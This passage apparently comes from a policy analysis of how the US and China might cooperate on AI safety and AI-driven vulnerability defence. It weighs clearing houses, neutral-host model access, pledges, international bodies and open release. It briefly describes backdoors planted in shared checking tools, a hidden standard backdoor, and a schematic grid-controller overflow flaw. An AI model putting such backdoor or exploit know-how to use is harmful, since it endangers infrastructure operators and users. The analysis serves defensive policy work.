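| Supervised use | A model's answers | One essay; with a neutral host, a logical option |
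| Pooled international body | Research, and access to AI | A Cambridge researcher |
| Open release | The model itself | Chinese developers, by doing it |

### Four tests for cooperation between rivals

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) sets out four risks of joint research on AI safety. The research may make the most capable models everywhere more powerful, and so more dangerous. It may help the rival's AI more than one's own. It may reveal secrets about other technology, as when a study of AI attacks on power grids needs details of the grid. It may also let a partner do harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in shared software.

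They apply these tests to four areas in which cooperation has begun or has prominent supporters.

| Area | Improves the best models | Helps the rival more | Reveals secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying claims about AI | Mostly not | Mostly not | Possibly, about chips and data centres | Possibly, through a backdoor in the checking tool |
| Shared protocols | No | Very little | Avoidable by choice of topic | Not directly, but states may bend standards |
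| Shared infrastructure | Possibly | Unlikely to go unnoticed | Possibly | Yes, by misuse or tampering |
| Evaluating models | Not directly | Yes, if it teaches ways to draw out dangerous abilities | Yes, in tests of cyberattack | Yes, if testers get access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols suit rivals best, though they don't rule out the other two. Verification suits rivals because it can be limited to claims that both sides already know about. For example, an inspector who receives a model and a set of data can check whether the developer trained the model on that data, and learns far less than by asking what data went into the model. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory with only certified sensors of an agreed resolution, which the observed country could inspect before take-off.

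Bucknall and colleagues judge these risks without weighing them against the benefits, and they do not assess exchanging information about software flaws. By their tests, such an exchange would do little for either side's AI, but it could show a rival what equipment a utility uses and let the rival attack before the flaw is fixed.

### Exchanging good practice

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, proposes the most modest design. Specialists from both governments would meet regularly and explain how they test models, limit misuse and keep models inside secure environments. They would begin with a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and AI errors that could damage critical infrastructure.

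MacCarthy and Schonander insist that these meetings should not be negotiations. Each country would adopt a safeguard because it found the safeguard useful, whatever the other did. They see the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as a model because, in their account, the two presidents negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants more, including agreements that would place some limits on Chinese AI and modest limits on American AI.

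If an exchange involves no promises, neither side can cheat much. A party could withhold its best methods, but the other would lose little. The more serious danger is leaking knowledge that improves models. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which testers value and which also makes models perform better. A Chinese tester who learned such a trick from an American one could use it to improve a Chinese model.

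The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that both countries publish their latest research on alignment and control, meaning how to make models pursue the intended aims and how to restrain them when they do not. This proposal hardly needs verification, because even if only the Americans published, Chinese developers might build the methods into models that anyone can download, which would make Americans safer. The same argument applies to methods of repairing software, but not to methods of finding flaws in it.

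Chinese proposals are similar but broader. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University, Sun Chenghao suggests pilot projects on early warning for public health and on forecasting infectious disease. These would be shared defences outside computing and would reveal little about either side's most capable models. In a separate essay in September, Xiao asks for a technical working group that meets regularly and for safe venues, for example in third countries. Xiao also advises both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Washington imposed new measures of this kind before the Shenzhen summit in November.

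#### Who should attend

MacCarthy and Schonander blame the poor result of the 2024 Geneva talks partly on who attended. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the talks drifted into politics and trade. Xiao describes the difficulty as an "expertise-authority gap", because companies and universities understand frontier AI while governments make the decisions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the skills that the talks need, from technical evaluation and national security to industrial policy and diplomacy, and no single ministry has all of them.

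#### How a standard can hide a weapon

Good practice can eventually become a formal standard, and states may use standards against each other. A 2005 international encryption standard included a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. In 2007 two researchers showed that whoever chose the generator's constants could also hold a secret key for predicting its output, and so break encryption that relied on it.

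The US standards agency had chosen its main encryption method very differently a few years earlier, through an open competition that ran from 1997 to 2000. Cryptographers around the world tried to break the candidates, and a Belgian design won. A Chinese engineer can use it without trusting the US government, because many independent people have tried to break it and failed. Joint standards for AI defence would need the same openness.

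### Pledges and a catch-up period

China Books Review's essay "Before parity" proposes that the United States restate its opposition to Chinese attacks on civilian infrastructure and promise not to carry out such attacks itself. It also proposes a "catch-up period" for defenders, which would begin when a new model passed an agreed threshold well above the level of existing models. China would accept the same restraint if one of its models overtook the American ones.

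The parties would exchange only promises and, presumably, notification that a model had passed the threshold. That notification could help a rival by revealing that a certain ability was achievable and roughly when a competitor had achieved it. The essay does not specify how long the period would last, who would measure the threshold, or what a government could do with the model in the meantime.

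The Chinese company Z.ai has already tried something similar on its own. In August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the parameters of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners would get access first.

Two weeks is also the average time maintainers took to patch a serious flaw reported under Project Glasswing. A defender who found a flaw on the first day might therefore not get a patch until the last day, with no time left to install it. A useful catch-up period for power stations and hospitals would have to last months, and a company that waited that long could lose customers to a competitor.

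#### Red lines from the expert dialogue

American and Chinese specialists have discussed such pledges since 2019 in a dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua. Two participants published proposals in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only a human should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. This rule would prevent accidents but still permit an attack that a general ordered.

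Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wants protections for energy, finance and health care, and a ban on AI attacking nuclear command systems by itself. Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", since both countries could use the phrase while leaving very different decisions to machines. Xiao suggests that the governments agree on protected categories of infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Neither government has publicly endorsed Sisson's or Jiang's proposals.

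Outsiders could easily see whether a developer had released a model too early, but not whether an intelligence agency was using it during the catch-up period. A pledge not to attack infrastructure is also hard to check until somebody causes damage, as the Volt Typhoon intrusions showed. "Before parity" would make closer cooperation depend on measurable changes in China's conduct. FireEye's count of intrusions after the 2015 agreement suggests companies could measure a large change, but they might miss hackers who had become better at hiding.

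#### A telephone that someone answers

Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's automatic defences might respond to suspicious activity, the other country might mistake the response for an attack, and both could retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing military line because Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Freeman says no Chinese official will talk until the leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days.

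Xiao suggests emergency contact points between particular agencies, which might shorten this delay if technicians could confirm basic facts without waiting for their leaders. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the United States and China need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. The two governments could form that habit through routine exchanges about ordinary software flaws.

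### A clearing house for findings

A clearing house collects reports of vulnerabilities, checks them, and passes them to the people who can make repairs. The White House has proposed a US clearing house called Gold Eagle, which government and private infrastructure companies would share. CPO Magazine's *New White House AI Platform to Foster Public-Private Coordination on Security Vulnerabilities* presents it mainly as a response to what Mythos Preview found. According to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, organisations cannot repair everything, so Gold Eagle would decide which findings need immediate action and explain how to fix them.

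A version connecting the United States and China is a logical option. Xiao comes closest to proposing one, listing "AI vulnerability notification" among the subjects the two governments should communicate about. The phrase could mean flaws that AI finds in ordinary software or flaws in AI systems themselves.

Such a clearing house would pass on reports, warnings and fixes, but never the model that found the flaws. Any company or government could submit a finding, because the clearing house would test each flaw and not need to know which model had found it. The two national response teams could run it together, or a third country could host it. Other countries could join for the products they use.

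#### A flaw in a power-grid controller

Suppose power companies in both countries use the same controller, made by a European company, to open and close circuit breakers. The controller sets aside 256 bytes of memory for each incoming message, and the next byte records whether the sender has logged in. A message of 257 bytes overwrites that record, so a stranger on the network can pass for a logged-in operator and cut off the power. The account below uses invented dates but real legal deadlines.

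On day 0, an American power company's engineers find the flaw using an AI tool, then confirm it on a spare controller. They send a report to the clearing house and publish a cryptographic hash of the report to prove its date.

*Day 3.* The clearing house reproduces the flaw. It checks the controller's software bill of materials, an inventory of its components, and finds the faulty code in a library that two other manufacturers also use. CyberScoop published a recommendation that Gold Eagle rely on such inventories, because without them nobody can trace a faulty component through the supply chain. The inventory keeps the clearing house from repairing only the controller and leaving the other manufacturers' products exposed.

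On day 4, the clearing house sends the full report to all three manufacturers. At the same time, it sends both national response teams a short warning that names the products and advises operators to accept connections only from their own control rooms. Blocking messages longer than 256 bytes would disrupt less traffic, but the warning omits this advice because including it would show an attacker exactly where to look.

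By day 6, any of the manufacturers that supply the product in China must have reported the flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology under the 48-hour rule. The clearing house cannot keep the details from the Chinese state after that, so American operators have two days to shield their controllers. Chinese operators also have a complaint, because only Americans knew about the flaw for the first four days.

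By day 30, the manufacturers have a patch. One power company in each country tries it on spare equipment, since a faulty update could itself cause a blackout. Chinese engineers receive a simple test that shows whether a controller has the patch. The clearing house does not send the Chinese ministry a working exploit, which would normally need an American export licence.

On day 45, the manufacturers release the patch, and operators install it when they next shut down equipment for maintenance. If each controller is shut down once every six months, and the shutdowns are spread evenly over the year, half of the controllers will still be unpatched on day 135. Until all of them are patched, the two response teams tell each other about any address that probes the controllers.

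If the clearing house used Anthropic's disclosure rule, it would publish the details within 135 days of telling the manufacturers, or by day 139, when nearly half the controllers would still be vulnerable. A clearing house for industrial equipment should therefore tie publication to installation of the fixes, with a final deadline so that manufacturers do not delay forever. A similar recommendation in CyberScoop is that officials should judge a clearing house by how much it fixes and publish figures on how quickly users adopt the fixes.

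### Checking that a partner shares

A member of the clearing house could cheat by sending worthless reports, hiding its best findings, or using a finding to attack before the other side had made repairs.

The clearing house can easily catch worthless reports because it tries to reproduce every reported flaw. Hidden findings are much harder to detect, since no inspector can prove that a government has nothing more in its files. Published hashes do not help, because a government that wants to keep a flaw secret will not publish a hash of it.

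A government that hides a flaw in shared software must either leave its own systems exposed to a rival that may find the same flaw, or protect them in a way that others may notice. Anyone who scans the internet can sometimes see that servers in one country reject a kind of message that servers elsewhere accept, and may ask why. This check works poorly for power grids and military networks, which outsiders mostly cannot scan.

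An attack that comes before a flaw is repaired also leaves some evidence. The clearing house could put a different harmless marker in each copy of a report, such as an unusual number in a sample message. If attackers later used that number, investigators would know which copy had leaked. A careful attacker would change the number, and an attack without it would not show whether a report had leaked, because someone else may have found the flaw independently. Microsoft faced this uncertainty after the SharePoint attacks of 2025.

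The two governments could also begin with flaws that both already know about, since these are worth little as secrets and endanger both countries. A cryptographic method called private set intersection lets two parties learn which entries appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. Comparing ordinary hashes of the flaws' locations would not be safe, because a program with a million lines has only a million possible line numbers, and a computer could hash them all in seconds and look for matches. Even with private set intersection, a dishonest party could submit every line number as a guess, so the two sides would have to limit the length of their lists. They would also have to describe each flaw in exactly the same way. This too is only a logical option for government stocks of secret flaws.

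Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could hide a backdoor in the checking software and use it to feign compliance. They suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws in them.

### Supervised use through a neutral host

"Before parity" proposes that the United States offer some important Chinese companies tightly controlled access to Anthropic's Mythos model in return for Chinese restraint. Anthropic's engineers would use the model to test the companies' code, up to a fixed number of tokens. The companies would receive the results but would never operate the model themselves. Institutions in allied countries would face fewer restrictions.

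Under this offer, a Chinese bank would have to show its code to an American company. A neutral host, such as a technical institute in Switzerland or Singapore, might make that easier. The developer would install the model on locked machines at the institute, the bank would bring its code, and the institute's staff would run the search and hand over a report. This version is a logical possibility that nobody appears to have published.

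A neutral host would keep the developer from seeing the bank's code, but the model's parameters would be stored outside the developer's own buildings, where Chinese, Russian or other spies might steal them. The host's staff would also learn about weaknesses in a foreign bank. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure environments that keep test data private. Such environments might eventually reduce the need to trust the staff.

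A limit on tokens would make it harder to copy the model through distillation, but it should apply mainly to the model's output, since an imitator learns nothing from the model reading input. A bank with 10 million lines of code might need 100 million input tokens for the model to read it once, assuming about ten tokens a line. That would cost $2,500 at Project Glasswing's price of $25 per million input tokens. A strict limit on input and output combined would block the bank's legitimate use before it prevented distillation.

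The host could detect some cheating from its records, such as a bank submitting an American company's code. But it could not tell whether the bank had fixed the flaws reported to it or passed them to an intelligence agency. Flaws in software that only the bank uses would be little help in attacking others, so the host could limit searches to such software and send any flaws it found in shared components straight to the maintainers.

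Trust is low on the Chinese side as well. Xiao recounts that the China National Vulnerability Database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. A neutral host also could not promise lasting access, because the US government could order the American developer to withdraw the model, as it did in June.

MacCarthy and Schonander agree that access for Chinese institutions might be useful for defence, but would keep it off the agenda entirely. They quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls the idea "politically radioactive" in the United States. They worry that a dispute over Mythos could wreck talks about dangers on which the two governments might otherwise make progress. That is a good reason to keep access out of the first meetings, but it has little bearing on whether a later, narrow trial would be safe.

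### A pooled international body

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would promote research, share the benefits of AI, and check that countries regulate their largest training runs. A separate agreement would deny advanced chips to countries without certified rules.

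Belfield thinks this is feasible because so few companies can make the equipment. Many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could visit data centres and send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. But inspectors might also learn how a data centre protects itself, which its owner would not want a rival to know.

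These checks would detect a large secret training run much better than a secret search for software flaws, because the search takes far less computing. Belfield acknowledges that the design becomes less convincing if developers learn to train frontier models with less computing. China also has a political objection, because the agency would depend on the kind of chip controls that China wants the United States to remove.

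#### What INTELSAT shared

INTELSAT, which ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites, shows how countries can share a service without sharing its most dangerous part. The United States and its partners founded it in 1964. Member countries owned the network jointly, and engineers taught them to build ground stations to send and receive signals. Only a few countries controlled the rockets, because a country that could launch a satellite could also build a long-range missile. A joint AI organisation could similarly keep the model in one place and share the model's findings with members.

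INTELSAT did not bring rivals together in its early years. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own network, Intersputnik. The United States could set favourable terms because it was years ahead in communications satellites and other countries had no comparable service to join. The US lead over China in AI is a matter of months, so Beijing has less reason to accept a body designed in Washington.

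Pooling research would require still more cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues consider a shared computing centre for AI safety, on the model of joint physics laboratories. ITER, an international project to develop fusion power, is nine years behind schedule, as they note, and a similar delay would be too long for software defence.

#### The United Nations and Shanghai

The UN offers the widest membership, but its bodies mostly assess and discuss AI. Its advisory body on AI recommended a scientific panel and shared computing infrastructure. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create a 40-member panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither has a mandate to exchange information about software flaws. The UN's new permanent body on cyber security has a more relevant remit, but its working groups have not yet met.

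China has focused on a separate organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists general aims, such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia among the founders and says the organisation is outside the UN system. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, still attended the signing. He said the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

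China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The organisation had 38 founding members by then, and China was the first of them to approve the agreement, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports. The organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

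WAICO could train response teams in poorer countries, since Xi has promised 5,000 places on AI courses for developing countries over five years. It is poorly suited to hosting an arrangement with the United States, which is not a member. Xiao reports that some in Washington see it as China's answer to Pax Silica, the American-led agreement on AI supply chains. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep talks between the United States and China separate from both WAICO and the idea of an American-led coalition to write AI rules.

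### Open release

A developer that publishes a model's parameters shares the whole model with everyone at once. This requires no treaty, and no member can be expelled or secretly cut off. Chinese companies already do this, mostly for commercial reasons. Xi praised openness in a speech in Shanghai in July, and the Center for American Progress notes that many took this to mean open models.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the American export order against Anthropic's models. *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* (Sivesind, 2026) cites tests by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 detected certain vulnerabilities roughly as well as Anthropic's model. It did much worse at building exploits in the later British and American tests. A model that is good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them would be close to ideal for open release. But the gap may not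 last, because Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities and warned two months later that the model could exploit them too.

*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes how Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to defend itself in July. This is the strongest practical case for openness, but attackers can download the same model.

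A state would cheat by keeping its best model private while encouraging others to publish theirs, and outsiders would notice only when the private model appeared. MacCarthy and Schonander would not press China to abandon open models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. They instead suggest joint research on making open models safer, which is an unsolved problem.

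### Defence organised among allies

Other proposals would organise defence without China. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a coalition of countries "ready, willing, and able" to assess AI threats and develop countermeasures together. A small group would handle defence, a larger one would set responsibilities for AI producers and suppliers, and the largest would serve other countries.

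Supporters of a coalition mainly argue that defenders have to study the worst things a hostile state could do. Biologists who design vaccines work with dangerous pathogens, and AI defenders may similarly need to work with dangerous models, classified intelligence and data from government networks. The United States could hardly invite China to help assess Chinese attacks. Coalition members could also share exploits and incomplete findings that would be too risky to give a rival.

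Belfield's allied project would train frontier models jointly and leave agreements with adversaries to the last of five phases. "Before parity" warns against cooperating too soon. It argues from the history of nuclear weapons that Beijing will not talk seriously about control until it has comparable AI, and that China's record of spying and planting cyberweapons in advance makes trust difficult. It still recommends making reciprocal pledges now, while the United States can influence their terms.

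A coalition is easier to build than any arrangement with China, and Project Glasswing already looks somewhat like one. But a coalition cannot repair a Chinese bank's own software, and members that depend on that bank stay exposed. It also needs a way to tell Chinese operators about flaws in equipment that both sides use, or attackers may study the coalition's patches and exploit the flaws in China before operators there fix them. The coalition could send China only warnings and finished repairs through the clearing house, and keep its exploits and intelligence to itself.
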